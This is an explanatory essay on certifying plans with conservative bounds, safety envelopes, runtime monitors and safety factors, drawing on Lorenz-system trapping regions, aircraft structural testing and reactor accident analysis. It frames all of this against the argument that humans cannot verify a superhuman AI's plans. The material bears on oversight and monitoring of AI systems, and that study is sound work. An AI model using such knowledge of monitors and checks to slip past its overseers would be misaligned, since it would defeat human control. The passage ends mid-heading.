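# Certifying plans with conservative bounds and safety envelopes instead of exact forecasts

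## What it means to bound an outcome without predicting it

Engineers and regulators often have to approve something before they know how it will turn out. They can forecast the outcome and judge the forecast, or they can show that the outcome must fall within limits they are willing to accept. For example, an inspector can certify a lift for 630 kilograms without predicting who will ride in it. This second approach, also called conservative analysis, worst-case design or safety verification, has a long record in aviation, nuclear power and control engineering. It relies on a bound, which is a limit that a quantity cannot cross under stated assumptions, even if its exact value is unknown.

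The practice matters to a current dispute about artificial intelligence because a familiar argument in that dispute implies that nobody can check a plan without redoing the planner's work.

### The parity argument and the reply to it

The parity argument holds that checking a plan takes as much work as making it. The generator is whatever produces the plan, such as a designer, a pilot, a learned controller or an AI agent. It picks a plan by predicting what each candidate would lead to. The verifier is whatever decides whether the plan may go ahead. To judge whether the consequences are acceptable, the verifier has to work them out, which means repeating the generator's prediction. On this argument, a verifier that predicts less well than the generator cannot check the plan at all.

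Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, notes that people tend to assume verifying takes about as much effort as generating, because they think the verifier must retrace the generator's steps. Factoring is Cook's counterexample. Anyone with a computer can confirm in a split second that two 1,000-digit primes multiply to a given number, but finding the primes from the product is practically impossible. How far such cases generalise is debated. They are of limited help in checking a plan for the physical world, though, because multiplying the primes verifies the answer immediately, while a plan has to be carried out before anyone can see its effects.

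In *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that people cannot inspect the output of an AI smarter than they are and determine whether its consequences will be good. The consequences depend on how the output plays out in the real world, a huge and only partly known domain. Such an AI also searches options that people never consider. He adds that if people could trace all the effects of its actions in advance, it would have to be much weaker than they are in that domain.

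There are two complaints here. One is that prediction may be too hard for the verifier even when the rules of the domain are known. The other is that the rules may not be known. They are worth separating because the reply to the parity argument deals with them very differently.

The reply disputes that checking whether the consequences are acceptable requires knowing what they are. A verifier needs to know only that no outcome the assumptions allow is unacceptable. That is less information than a forecast, but it seems to take more work to establish, since a forecast follows a single future and a bound has to cover every future the assumptions permit, usually infinitely many. The reply is therefore useful only if there are ways to cover all of these futures at once without examining each one.

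### One picture and its vocabulary

Most of the terms fit into one drawing of nested sets.

```
+-- acceptable region ---------------------------+
|   +-- over-approximation (edge = bound) ---+   |
|   |   +-- reachable set ---------------+   |   |
|   |   |   *  the outcome that occurs   |   |   |
|   |   +--------------------------------+   |   |
|   +----------------------------------------+   |
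+------------------------------------------------+
```

A forecaster tries to predict the state a system will actually end up in. A verifier can instead work with the reachable set, which contains every state the system can get to from given starting states under given disturbances. This set usually can't be computed exactly either, so engineers compute an over-approximation, a simpler set such as a box or a ball that contains the whole reachable set and usually other states too. If the over-approximation fits inside the acceptable region, so does the actual outcome, and the verifier can approve the plan without predicting which state will occur.

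A check is sound if it never approves an unsafe plan as long as its assumptions hold. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a verifier that rejects every plan is sound. When the bound extends outside the safe region, a sound verifier must reject the plan, even though the reachable set may lie well inside that region. A check is conservative if it rejects some safe plans to avoid approving unsafe ones. The bound's looseness is the gap between it and the worst outcome that can actually occur, and a bound too loose to separate good plans from bad is uninformative.

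A moving system can be in an acceptable state now and still be unable to remain in one. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial on safety monitors, gives the example of a car approaching a wall. At two feet from the wall and 100 miles an hour, the car has not hit anything, so its present state breaks no rule, but no driver can prevent the crash. The verifier therefore needs a smaller set within the acceptable region, called the safety envelope, containing only states from which the system can remain acceptable. For the car, these are the combinations of distance and speed at which the brakes can still stop it in time. The envelope must be *forward invariant* under whatever controller is in charge, meaning that a system that starts inside it never leaves.

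Finally, a certificate is an object, such as a proof or a suitable function, that makes a safety claim quick to check. Finding one may be hard. In *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato make precise the common belief that discovering true assertions about a program is harder than checking assertions someone else has supplied. The party who relies on a certificate need not be the one who finds it, which matters for the parity argument.

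### A system nobody can forecast

The Lorenz equations show all of this in three lines. Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used them as a drastically simplified model of a fluid layer heated from below. With the standard constants (σ = 10, ρ = 28, β = 8/3) they are:

dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

Here x measures how strongly the fluid turns over, and y and z describe how temperature varies within it. Nothing in the equations is random, so the present state determines the entire future. Yet Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, showed that in systems whose motion never settles into repetition, two states that differ imperceptibly can evolve into considerably different ones. Any error in observing the present may therefore make an acceptable prediction of the distant future impossible.

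*A Self-Adaptive Algorithm of the Clean Numerical Simulation (CNS) for Chaos* (Qin and Liao, 2023) reports that an error in the Lorenz system grows as about exp(0.91t), or tenfold every 2.5 units of time. Ordinary double-precision arithmetic carries about 16 digits, and its rounding errors spoil the computed path after roughly t = 32. By t = 10,000, the amplification factor is close to 10 to the power 4,000.

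Computing with more digits can counter this. In *On the mathematically reliable long-term simulation of chaotic solutions of Lorenz equation*, Liao and Wang (2013) carried 4,180 digits throughout the calculation. They used 1,200 processors of a Chinese national supercomputer for about 221 hours and obtained the first reliable path up to t = 10,000, where x is −15.8173. A decade later, Qin and Liao cut the time to 37.2 hours, again on 1,200 processors, mainly by dropping digits during the run as they became unnecessary.

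The forecast holds only for a starting point exact to about 4,000 digits, and Liao and Wang doubt that the forecast has physical meaning. They estimate that thermal fluctuation alone makes the temperature of even a very large body of air uncertain by about one part in 10^19. When they shifted the starting value of z by 10^−20, the new path diverged from the original soon after t = 51. More computing power therefore cannot produce such a long forecast for a real fluid, because no real starting state is precise enough.

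### A bound on the same system

The paper that made this instability famous also contains a proof that, in a broad class of such systems, every path ends up inside a bounded region. Lorenz argued that the energy cannot stay large if, whenever it is large, friction removes it faster than heating supplies it. For the three equations above, the calculation takes a few lines of school algebra.

Take the squared distance from the point (0, 0, 38):

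V = x² + y² + (z − 38)²

As the state moves, V changes at the rate 2x·(dx/dt) + 2y·(dy/dt) + 2(z − 38)·(dz/dt). Substitute the equations and multiply out. The y term contributes −xyz and the z term contributes +xyz, so the cubic terms cancel. The products xy come with coefficients 10 (from the first equation), 28 (from the second) and −38 (from the third), so they cancel as well. This is the whole reason for choosing 38. What remains is

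dV/dt = −2(10x² + y² + (8/3)z² − (8/3)·38·z)

Only the last term can make V rise, and it grows in proportion to z while the others grow as squares, so V falls at points far enough from the origin. Completing the square in z shows that V can rise only where 10x² + y² + (8/3)(z − 19)² is less than (8/3)·19², or about 963. This region is an ellipsoid centred at (0, 0, 19) that extends 9.8 units from its centre in the x direction, 31 in the y direction and 19 in the z direction. Its farthest points from (0, 0, 38) are (0, ±24.8, 7.6), at a distance of 39.25.

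Outside the ball of radius 39.25 around (0, 0, 38), therefore, V is always falling. Every path, from every starting point, enters that ball, and once inside it never leaves, because to get out V would have to rise at a place where it cannot. Such a ball is a *trapping region*. Liao, Heide and colleagues (2024), in *A Convex Optimization Approach to Compute Trapping Regions for Lossless Quadratic Systems*, obtain the same centre and the same radius by computer. (This is Shih-Chi Liao; the supercomputer forecasts are the work of Shijun Liao.)

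This argument bounds x without solving the equations, so its result is modest. The supercomputer gives x = −15.8173 at t = 10,000 for one exact start. The algebra gives only a range, from −39.25 to 39.25, but the range holds for every start and at every time after the path has entered the ball. It can't show which way the fluid is turning at t = 10,000, but it is enough for someone whose apparatus breaks when x passes 50. The butterfly effect doesn't matter to them, because paths that diverge from one another still stay inside the ball.

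The argument also works when the equations are only partly known. Suppose the heating is unsteady, so that ρ varies between 25 and 31, however fast and however irregularly. The xy terms no longer cancel exactly, but the remainder is never more than 3xy in size, and the −10x² and −y² terms outweigh it. Repeating the calculation gives a ball around the same centre with a radius of about 42.2, three units larger than before. This bound holds however ρ varies within that range, whereas an unknown disturbance of more than ten per cent would make a long forecast impossible.

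This example shows that an outcome can sometimes be judged without being predicted. It does much less to answer Yudkowsky's other complaint, about a world whose rules people only partly know. The verifier here had the exact equations, or at least a guaranteed range for the one uncertain constant. Algebra can't supply such a guarantee for a medicine, a market or a crowd, and the example doesn't show where else it could come from.

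### Functions that decrease along every path

V is a Lyapunov function, named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. Classically, such a function of the system's state decreases along every path, like the height of a ball rolling into a bowl, which proves that the system settles at the bottom. The Lorenz system never settles, and V decreases only outside the trapping region, so it proves that the state stays confined.

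Proving safety often requires less. A *barrier certificate* is a function that is negative or zero at every permitted starting state, positive at every unsafe state, and unable to rise through zero along any path. A path that starts at a permitted state therefore never reaches an unsafe one. The expression V − 39.25² is a barrier certificate for the Lorenz system if the system starts inside the ball and "unsafe" means x above 50. In *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, a survey of proof methods for learned robot controllers, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) classify both kinds as certificate functions.

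With these functions, covering all futures need not take more work than following one. The verifier checks an inequality about states at a single instant, and the inequality then holds along every path because every path consists of such instants. Because the check does not depend on time, the bound does not deteriorate at t = 10,000.

Most of the effort goes into finding the function. For Lorenz-type systems, Liao and colleagues reduced the search for a suitable centre to a standard optimisation problem. Solving it either gives a centre or proves that none exists. They tested the method on artificial systems with up to 669 variables, made by mixing as many as 223 copies of the Lorenz equations. Most other systems have no set method for finding the function.

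### How loose the bound is

In simulation, x stays within about 20 of zero, but the proof only guarantees that it stays within 39.25, the limit set by the ball, so the proven bound is about twice the simulated worst case.

Part of the fault lies in the shape. The set that the Lorenz paths settle on is much narrower in the x direction than in the others, and a ball is equally wide in all directions. Goluskin (2018), in *Bounding extrema over global attractors using polynomial optimization*, found that the smallest ball enclosing this set still has a radius of 32.7, so no ball, however cleverly chosen, can give a good limit on x. Goluskin therefore let a computer search for the function V that gives the best limit on one chosen quantity, with the requirement that certain expressions be sums of squares. A sum of squares cannot be negative, and anyone can confirm the decomposition by multiplying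 it out. With V restricted to quadratic functions the best limit on x was 33.3. With terms up to the fourth power it was 19.84, and the largest x that Goluskin could find on any actual path was 19.83. (These computed limits carry small rounding errors, so they fall a little short of strict proof. The hand calculation does not have that problem.)

The table shows what a verifier would decide with each certificate if the equipment could tolerate values of x up to 50, 25 or 15. The first row uses an older general formula that Liao and colleagues took as their baseline. This formula assumes the worst possible alignment of two quantities that do not in fact align.

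| Certificate | Proven limit on x | Equipment limit 50 | Equipment limit 25 | Equipment limit 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball from the older formula | 101.33 | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| Ball around (0, 0, 38) | 39.25 | approve | refuse | refuse |
| Best quadratic V | 33.3 | approve | refuse | refuse |
| Fourth-power V | 19.84 | approve | approve | refuse |
| *What the system does* | *about 19.83* | *safe* | *safe* | *unsafe* |

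No certificate in the table approves the unsafe case, which is what soundness requires. The refusals in the column for 25 reflect conservatism, and only the fourth-power certificate avoids them. The older formula is uninformative for all three questions. The fluid is the same throughout, so the looseness of a bound depends on the certificate as well as the system, and more work on the certificate can sometimes remove it.

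The work needed to prove a useful bound depends on the system. Goluskin also looked for a lower limit on the rate at which energy dissipates in a nine-variable model of a fluid on the verge of turbulence. Quadratic functions gave a limit of only 0.0001 (after rescaling), which is nearly useless because the rate is always positive. Polynomials of degree four, six and eight raised the limit to 0.030, 0.130 and 0.218. The smallest value found in a search over 20,000 simulated paths was 0.268. At degree ten the computation became numerically unreliable. For a six-variable model of air flowing over a wing section, Bhattacharjee, Liao and colleagues (*Trapping Regions for Quadratic Systems with Generalized Lossless Nonlinearities*, 2026) cut the proven limit on the size of the state from 2,031 to 481 by choosing a better centre and function.

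Outside textbook examples, the true worst case is usually unknown, but simulation can help show how far a proven bound might overshoot it. For a four-variable relative of the Lorenz system, Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved an upper limit of 50.9, and the largest value in 1,000 simulations was 42.3. The true maximum lies between the two, so the bound is at most about a fifth too high. Simulation cannot replace the proof because it can miss the extremes and underestimate the worst case. Goluskin ran the Lorenz equations from random starts for ten million steps and recovered the true extremes to only one or two digits. Manganaris and colleagues similarly distinguish verification from *falsification*, the search for a case that breaks the rules. Falsification is good at finding faults, but failing to find one does not prove that none exist.

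A system can be harmless even when no certificate exists for it. Liao and colleagues mention a system in which nothing ever moves. Every path is bounded, but no function of the kind their test uses decreases anywhere, so the test finds no trapping region. A verifier who required one would reject a safe system.

### Three families of practice

Engineers rarely start from a Lyapunov function, but most of their methods for bounding outcomes fall into three families. With a safety factor, the designer estimates the largest load a structure will meet and builds it to survive a fixed multiple of that load. In worst-case and reachability analysis, the analyst lists what may go wrong and by how much, computes an over-approximation of everything that can follow, and compares it with the limit. This works as long as the computed set does not grow too large during the computation. A runtime monitor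 watches the system in operation and hands control to a simple, trusted fallback controller before the system leaves its envelope.

The runtime monitor is most directly relevant to the parity argument. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the safety check does not become harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat it when they replace that controller, because the monitor's only inputs are the system's state and the command about to take effect. The guarantee comes from a mathematical model of the machine, and they warn that it no longer holds when the machine departs significantly from the model.

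## An aircraft wing built for one and a half times its largest expected load

Aircraft engineers rely on a safety factor because they cannot bound an airliner's loads by algebra, as one can for the Lorenz system. Nobody has equations for the storms an airliner will encounter over thirty years or for how its pilots will fly it.

### Limit load and ultimate load

The rules for large aircraft define *limit load* as the largest load expected in service and *ultimate load* as limit load times a safety factor. The US Code of Federal Regulations (2010) sets the factor at 1.5 unless another rule specifies otherwise. The structure must bear limit load without harmful permanent deformation. It may deform permanently under ultimate load, but it must hold for at least three seconds. The European rules, which SKYbrary's *Ultimate Load* summarises, use the same factor and duration.

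For a hard pull-up, the limit load for a large airliner is usually 2.5 g, meaning that the wings carry two and a half times the aircraft's weight. The ultimate load is then 3.75 g. Gusts, landings and engine failures have their own limit loads. The manufacturer calculates the loads for many combinations of speed, weight and altitude and keeps the worst case for each part of the structure. These worst cases can represent every flight the aircraft will make, because a wing that survives the hardest bending should also survive anything gentler. This assumption is reasonable for a single load but much less safe for small loads repeated thousands of times, as the makers of the Comet airliner discovered.

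In a static test, engineers fix a complete airframe in a rig and pull on it until it reaches ultimate load. They can do this for only a few load cases, since the test often ruins the airframe. According to *Proof of Structure* (2014), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, showing compliance by test alone is impractical in most cases. Most of the evidence comes from calculation, and engineers use the tests to check whether the calculation is reliable. A new kind of structure normally needs tests up to ultimate load, while one very similar to an existing structure may need no new test.

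### Where the number came from

American designers in the 1920s used a single design load, at which the aircraft would break, and many assumed that this was about twice the load a pilot would impose. *Factor of Safety* (Muller and Schmid, 1978), a US Air Force history, describes how flight tests undermined this assumption. In 1924 James Doolittle pulled 7.8 g in an aircraft with a design load of 8.5 g, a margin of 9 per cent. By about 1930 pilots were regularly reaching two-thirds of the design load without damaging the structure. The Army Air Corps adopted a factor of 1.5 for tail loads in 1930 and made it a general design requirement in March 1934.

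Flight measurements did not settle what the factor should be. In one series of flights, the loads on a fighter's tail were about two-thirds of the design values. A first report assumed that the proper factor was 2 and recommended raising the design loads. A second report, on the same data, assumed a factor of 1.5 and treated the result as support for that factor. A. Epstein, who wrote the Air Corps structural specification of 1936, later called the origin of the factor "an opinion" about what was typical of service flying. *The 1.5 & 1.4 Ultimate Factors of Safety for Aircraft & Spacecraft* (Modlin and Zipay, 2014) adds that nobody could justify the factor statistically at the time.

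Engineers also disagree about what the extra 50 per cent is for. The second tail-load report justified it by citing imperfect material, approximate analysis and a general lack of knowledge about loads. In *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, the NASA engineers Zipay, Modlin and Larsen define its purpose more narrowly, as covering accidental loads above the limit, the extra bending that such loads cause, and parts that are thinner than the analysis assumed but still within tolerance. They deny that it covers scatter in material strength, errors in the structural model or bad workmanship, and they regard it as luck if the margin saves a badly built part. Analysts are supposed to deal with material scatter separately, by using strength values with their own statistical basis, and quality inspectors are supposed to catch defects such as misdrilled holes.

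I think the narrower reading is the safer one, because there is only one margin.

If one engineer counts on the 50 per cent margin to absorb a weak batch of metal and another counts on it to absorb a violent gust, they are counting the same margin twice. The limit load, the largest load expected in service, is an estimate, and the factor of 1.5 leaves room for it to be somewhat wrong. Aircraft have exceeded it in flight. In 1966 a BOAC Boeing 707 broke up over Japan in turbulence that took it far past its design limit. In 1985 a China Airlines 747 fell 30,000 feet, went through as much as 5 g, and survived.

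### Three tests near the line

Boeing tested the wings of the 777 on 14 January 1995. Aviation Week reported that the test took two and a half hours and bent each wing about 25 feet before both snapped at the forecast failure point, under a load of 500,000 pounds. Boeing's *Ultimate Load Test of 777 Wing, 1995* reports that they broke at 154 per cent of the maximum expected load, slightly above the required 150. Making a wing stronger than required adds weight that the airline has to carry, so designers try to exceed the requirement by very little.

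Airbus left no margin above the required load on the A380 wing. In February 2006, in Toulouse, the test wings ruptured between the engines with the tip 24.3 feet above its normal position. AviationPros' *Airbus Sees No Delay to A380 Service* gives the load as 1.45 times the limit load, 3.3 per cent short of the target of 1.5. HeraldNet's *A380 wing tests* (2006) quotes Alain Garcia, the company's head of engineering, as saying that its calculations had already shown "no margin at ultimate load" after a weight-saving programme. The computer model predicted the failure point to within 3 per cent, according to AIN's *Airbus thinks it has overcome A380 structural test failure* (2006), but without a margin, an error of that size in the wrong direction was enough to fail the test.

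Airbus did not repeat the test. Kingsley-Jones reported in Flight International that the company fitted an interim strengthening package to wings it had already built and redesigned the components for later ones. The European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) reviewed the analysis and approved the approach. The reinforcement for existing wings weighed 30 kilograms, with 16 in metal strips and 14 in bolts, according to a magazine report reposted as *A380 modification because of the test results*.

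The 777X came closer still, reaching 1.48 times limit load on 5 September 2019 before its fuselage skin buckled and tore under compression just behind the wing. AviationPros' *Boeing 777X's Fuselage Split Dramatically During September Stress Test* quotes an FAA engineer who expected Boeing to reinforce the weak area and cover the missing 1 per cent by analysis.

Both structures could carry over 40 per cent more than the largest load expected in service, so refusing to certify them would have been very conservative. The repairs were sensible, but for the last few per cent the verifier was relying on the manufacturer's own model instead of a test, shortly after a test had exposed an error in that model or in the structure. Under the FAA guidance, whether a retest is needed depends on how well the manufacturer understands the failure and can validate the analysis.

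### Equal factors, unequal risks

A factor of 1.5 does not correspond to any particular chance of failure. Suppose that the load on a structure averages 100 units and its strength averages 150, and that both vary independently along bell curves. The structure fails when load exceeds strength. The *reliability index* measures the distance between the two averages in standard deviations of their difference:

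β = (mean strength − mean load) / √(σ_load² + σ_strength²)

With standard deviations of 10 for load and 7.5 for strength, the square root is 12.5 and β is 50/12.5 = 4.0. The chance of failure is then about 3 in 100,000. Doubling both standard deviations, to 20 and 15, leaves the ratio of average strength to average load at 1.5, but β falls to 2.0 and the chance of failure rises to about 2 per cent, some 700 times higher.

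(These are not failure rates for aircraft. The rules apply 1.5 to an unusually high load, and analysts normally use a cautious value for strength, so the gap between the averages is wider.)

Some loads vary very little. Leancrew's *Factors of safety* (2025), a post on an engineering blog, gives the example of a water tank, where the maximum load is nearly certain and a smaller factor would be enough. Design rules that use *partial factors* account for how much each load varies. The designer multiplies each load by its own factor, multiplies the strength by a reduction factor, and checks that the increased load stays below the reduced strength. In Missouri S&T's *Allowable Stresses and Loads*, which covers buildings, the structure's own weight gets one factor and the loads it is designed to hold get another.

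Code writers calibrate these factors to a target reliability index. In the simple case above, each quantity moves away from its average by an amount that depends on its share of the total uncertainty:

load factor = 1 + β·σ_load² / (mean load × √(σ_load² + σ_strength²))

The strength factor has the same form, but with a minus sign and the figures for strength. The table applies this to a target of 4.0. Its third case is a tank whose load has a standard deviation of only 2.

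| Case | σ of load | σ of strength | β at strength 150 | Load factor for β = 4 | Strength factor for β = 4 | Mean strength needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate scatter | 10 | 7.5 | 4.0 | 1.32 | 0.88 | 150 |
| Wide scatter | 20 | 15 | 2.0 | 1.64 | 0.82 | 200 |
| Water tank | 2 | 7.5 | 6.4 | 1.02 | 0.78 | 131 |

With a single factor of 1.5, the tank would be heavier than it needs to be and the structure with wide scatter would be too weak. Real codes use one set of factors for a whole class of structures, so they meet the target only approximately. Larsen and Raju, in *Moving Aerospace Structural Design Practice to a Load and Resistance Factor Approach*, describe the same method for aerospace, where it depends on intensive calibration studies of loads and strengths. This dependence is its main weakness because a failure chance of 3 in 100,000 comes from the far tails of the two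 curves, where there are few measurements. A different tail shape can make the calculated chance many times higher or lower.

### What the Comet's margin did not cover

All of this assumes that a structure's strength stays constant. The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952. In January 1954 one broke up near Elba, and in April another was lost near Naples, killing all 56 people aboard the two aircraft. The first had made 1,290 pressurised flights and the second about 900.

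The Comet's cabin had a larger static margin than a wing. British rules required it to withstand twice its working pressure, and de Havilland had designed it for two and a half times. But every flight pressurized and depressurized the cabin, and repeated loading can crack metal at stresses far below those that would break it in a single pull. Each cycle lengthens the crack slightly until the remaining metal can no longer carry an ordinary load. Investigators at the Royal Aircraft Establishment in Farnborough put a third Comet in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered its cabin pressure. The cabin failed after the equivalent of 3,057 flights, including those it had already made, with a crack at the corner of a window.

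De Havilland had tested for fatigue, and its test section had lasted some 18,000 cycles. But in an earlier static test, engineers had loaded the same section to about twice the working pressure, which stretched the metal at the window corners in a way that slowed later cracking. The fatigue result was misleading because the cabins in service had not been loaded this way.

The first general response to fatigue was *safe life*. TU Delft's *Design philosophies* (2018) defines this as the number of flights or hours during which strength is unlikely to fall below the design value. The operator retires the part when it reaches that number. Muller and Schmid report that the US Air Force used a factor of 4 on predicted life, so this method also has a margin, but it applies to time rather than load. The method still assumes that the part starts out without defects.

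*Damage tolerance* drops that assumption. The engineer supposes a crack is present from the first day, calculates how fast it grows, and shows that inspectors will find it before the structure becomes too weak. Alternative load paths and strips that stop tears can contain the damage in the meantime. Suppose a crack needs 12,000 flights to grow from the smallest size inspectors can usually find to a dangerous one. Inspections every 4,000 flights give them three chances to find it. If each inspection finds nine such cracks in ten, and the misses are independent, about one crack in a thousand escapes all three. The approval now depends on continued inspection, which serves a similar purpose to a runtime monitor but checks much less often.

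The A380 shows why both kinds of check are necessary. Its strengthened wing met the static requirement, but cracks later appeared in the brackets that fasten the wing skin to the internal ribs. AIN's *Airbus Aims To Put A380 Wing Crack Problem Behind It* (2012) reports that an EASA-approved inspection and repair programme allowed almost 80 aircraft to keep flying. EASA (2025) was still issuing instructions to inspect another part of the wing structure for cracks.

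### The price of checking and the price of strength

The destructive test takes up little of the total testing time. The 777's static wing test lasted two and a half hours, whereas its fatigue test ran from January 1995 to March 1997. In the fatigue test, Boeing used a hundred hydraulic actuators to put a separate airframe through 120,000 simulated flights, equivalent to 60 years' service (Boeing, 1997). For the later 787, Boeing ran more than 100,000 smaller tests in addition to those on full airframes.

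Checking a wing takes a lot of work. The verifier needs load calculations, material data and a structural model, but the designers need them too, so much of the work serves both. The verifier does not have to search through the designs that the manufacturer rejected or forecast what any particular aircraft will encounter, so the parity argument is wrong about the forecast.

The extra strength adds less weight than one might expect, because many parts of a wing, such as flaps, actuators and seals, hardly change with the factor. Zipay and colleagues estimate that lowering the factor from 1.5 to 1.4 would save 4 per cent of structural weight, and lowering it to 1.25 would save 10.5 per cent. They also use a simplified model of the risk, in which loads follow a bell curve and every airframe breaks at exactly ultimate load. If limit load is three standard deviations above the mean, the chance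 that a given load breaks the airframe is about 3 in a million with a factor of 1.5, 13 in a million with 1.4 and 88 in a million with 1.25.

Extra strength can also replace some testing. Muller and Schmid describe an Air Force practice for experimental aircraft, which were too few to justify a full test programme. Normally an aircraft could fly to only 80 per cent of its limit load until it had passed the ultimate-load test. If the designers raised the safety factor from 1.5 to 1.875, which is 1.5 divided by 0.8, the aircraft could fly to its full limit load after a milder ground test at 110 per cent of that load. On one fighter design, this added 338 pounds to a 5,095-pound structure.

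## A reactor accident bounded first by pessimism and then by statistics

Aircraft engineers apply their factor of 1.5 once, to the largest load they expect, whereas reactor engineers traditionally build margin into each input. They set every quantity that affects an accident to an unfavourable value and calculate what would follow. They do this for *design-basis accidents*, a short list of severe accidents that a plant's safety equipment must be able to handle. The classic example is the loss of coolant. Nobody can list every way a reactor might go wrong, so these few accidents represent the rest, as a handful of load cases do for a wing.

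### When a cooling pipe breaks

Ordinary water cools most power reactors. In a pressurised-water reactor, pumps drive it past the fuel at about 150 times atmospheric pressure, which keeps it liquid at around 300 °C. If a large pipe breaks, the water flashes to steam and most of it escapes within about half a minute. The chain reaction stops, but the radioactive products of fission keep releasing heat. This *decay heat* starts at 6 or 7 per cent of full power, roughly 200 megawatts in a large reactor, and takes a few hours to fall to about 1 per cent. Emergency tanks and pumps must replace the water before the fuel overheats.

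The fuel is a stack of uranium oxide pellets inside thin zirconium-alloy tubes, the *cladding*. Hot zirconium reacts with steam, giving off hydrogen and heat and leaving the metal brittle. The reaction speeds up as the temperature rises. The US rule, 10 CFR 50.46, is therefore mostly about cladding. Its text, in eCFR's *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*, limits the highest calculated cladding temperature to 2,200 °F (1,204 °C). Oxidation may consume at most 17 per cent of the cladding's thickness at any point. The hydrogen may not exceed 1 per cent of what would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted. The core must also keep a shape that water can cool, and the cooling must last as long as the decay heat requires.

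The temperature and oxidation limits are an indirect way to keep the fuel coolable. As the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) recounts in *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, its predecessor wanted the cladding to stay intact enough to hold the pellets in their separate rods, because a heap of loose pellets would be hard to cool.

An operator has to calculate the outcome for breaks of many sizes and locations, up to one that severs the largest pipe and lets water out of both ends. The operator does not have to predict which pipe will break, or whether any will.

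### Pessimism written into the rule

In 1974 this calculation had to follow Appendix K to the same regulations, which prescribes many of the inputs. The table lists some of them, from eCFR's *Appendix K to Part 50*.

| Input | What the analyst must assume |
|---|---|
| Reactor power before the break | 1.02 times the licensed power, to allow for instrument error |
| Decay heat from fission products | 1.2 times the value in a 1971 draft standard, for a reactor that has been running for ever |
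| Reaction of zirconium with steam | A 1962 equation, with steam never in short supply |
| Emergency water injected while escaping steam may sweep it away | All of it is lost (for certain breaks in pressurised-water reactors) |
| Cladding that has dried out | No return to efficient boiling while the reactor is still emptying |
| Very slow refilling | Steam alone cools the fuel |
| Safety equipment | Only what still works after the most damaging single failure |

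These assumptions compound. Decay heat is proportional to the earlier power, so the first two rows multiply to 1.02 × 1.2 = 1.224. The fuel in the calculation therefore gives off 22 per cent more decay heat than the standard predicts at licensed power. The remaining rows add heat from the cladding and reduce the cooling from water, boiling and pumps.

The result is an upper bound only if each assumption pushes the temperature up. More decay heat clearly does, but the effect of water leaving faster through the break is much less clear, because a faster flow empties the reactor sooner but also draws more water past the fuel. Appendix K therefore requires analysts to try at least three discharge rates, and lower ones as well if the hottest case may lie below the usual range. They must also try different distributions of power across the core and keep the worst. The method thus fixes an input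 at a pessimistic value when analysts know which direction is worse, and searches over some of the others, which is far less work than examining every possible accident.

The Dougall-Rohsenow formula, which estimates how much heat a film of steam carries off, was a permitted part of the calculation but turned out to overestimate cooling under some conditions. Models approved since October 1988 may not use it under those conditions. Older models may keep it until a change or correction lowers their calculated peak temperature by 50 °F or more. The regulators presumably tolerated this because the other assumptions were so pessimistic, but it means the method depends on its assumptions being conservative overall, not on each one being conservative.

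### What the pessimism hid

By the 1980s, experiments had shown that the total was very pessimistic. The best known were at the Loss-of-Fluid Test facility (LOFT) in Idaho, where engineers staged loss-of-coolant accidents in a small working reactor. In a 1982 test that simulated the complete break of a main pipe, the cladding peaked at about 1,480 °F. The calculated peak for the Palo Verde plant in Arizona, in the 2007 revision of its safety report, is 2,110 °F, only 90 degrees below the limit. The 630-degree gap is at best a rough indication of the pessimism, because some of it comes from differences between the reactors. LOFT's fuel rods were less than half the usual length, and its power was about an eightieth of Palo Verde's.

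A made-up example shows how stacking alone can produce a gap of this kind. Suppose a realistic calculation gives 1,500 °F, with five independent errors that each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 60 °F. Setting all five to a bad value, two standard deviations high, adds 5 × 120 °F and gives 2,100 °F. But independent errors rarely all raise the temperature that much at once. Their combined standard deviation is 60 × √5, or about 134 °F, so 95 per cent of outcomes lie below 1,500 + 1.645 × 134, or about 1,721 °F. The stacked figure is 379 °F higher, and the chance of an outcome above it is about 4 in a million.

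The surplus margin reduces how much electricity a plant can generate. An operator whose calculation reaches 2,200 °F has to limit the power of its hottest fuel, even if hundreds of those degrees are margin. The 2 per cent allowance for instrument error also limits output. Appendix K lets an operator assume a smaller error if its instruments justify it, and an operator that can measure power to within 0.5 per cent could raise output by about 1.5 per cent without changing the power level in the calculation.

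Stacked pessimism also gives a misleading picture of how the accident would unfold. In LOFT tests in 1978 and 1979, water rewetted and cooled the fuel while the reactor was still emptying, which Appendix K forbids analysts to assume. Equipment that suits the largest break may also work less well in more likely accidents. The NRC now accepts that relaxing the large-break analysis could make some plants safer, because operators could adjust their systems to deal better with small breaks.

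Since September 1988 the NRC has also let operators use a realistic model of the accident, provided that they compare the model with experiments, estimate the uncertainty and show "a high level of probability" that the result stays within the limits. NRC guidance sets that level at 95 per cent. Engineers call this *best-estimate-plus-uncertainty* analysis. Operators may still use Appendix K instead.

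A drawback of the change appeared later. In the early 1980s, experiments showed that used fuel can crumble during an accident and settle where the cladding has ballooned, which concentrates the heat there. Nobody knew this in 1974, so Appendix K makes no allowance for it. The NRC later found that the known pessimism elsewhere in Appendix K more than made up for the extra heat. It dropped the matter in 1995, expecting the newer realistic models to include crumbling explicitly.

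A realistic model can include only effects that somebody has discovered. The old pessimistic assumptions also gave some protection against undiscovered effects, though by luck, and nobody could say how much. Researchers kept finding new effects. In 2006 a team at the Halden reactor in Norway tested a piece of fuel that had delivered 91.5 gigawatt-days of energy per tonne of uranium, far above the US limit of 62 (an average over the rod). More than 40 per cent of the fuel had turned nearly to powder, and a large amount escaped through a split in the cladding. Two years later NRC researchers concluded that the limits in the rule might be too lenient for fuel that has been in the reactor for a long time.

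### Why fifty-nine runs are enough

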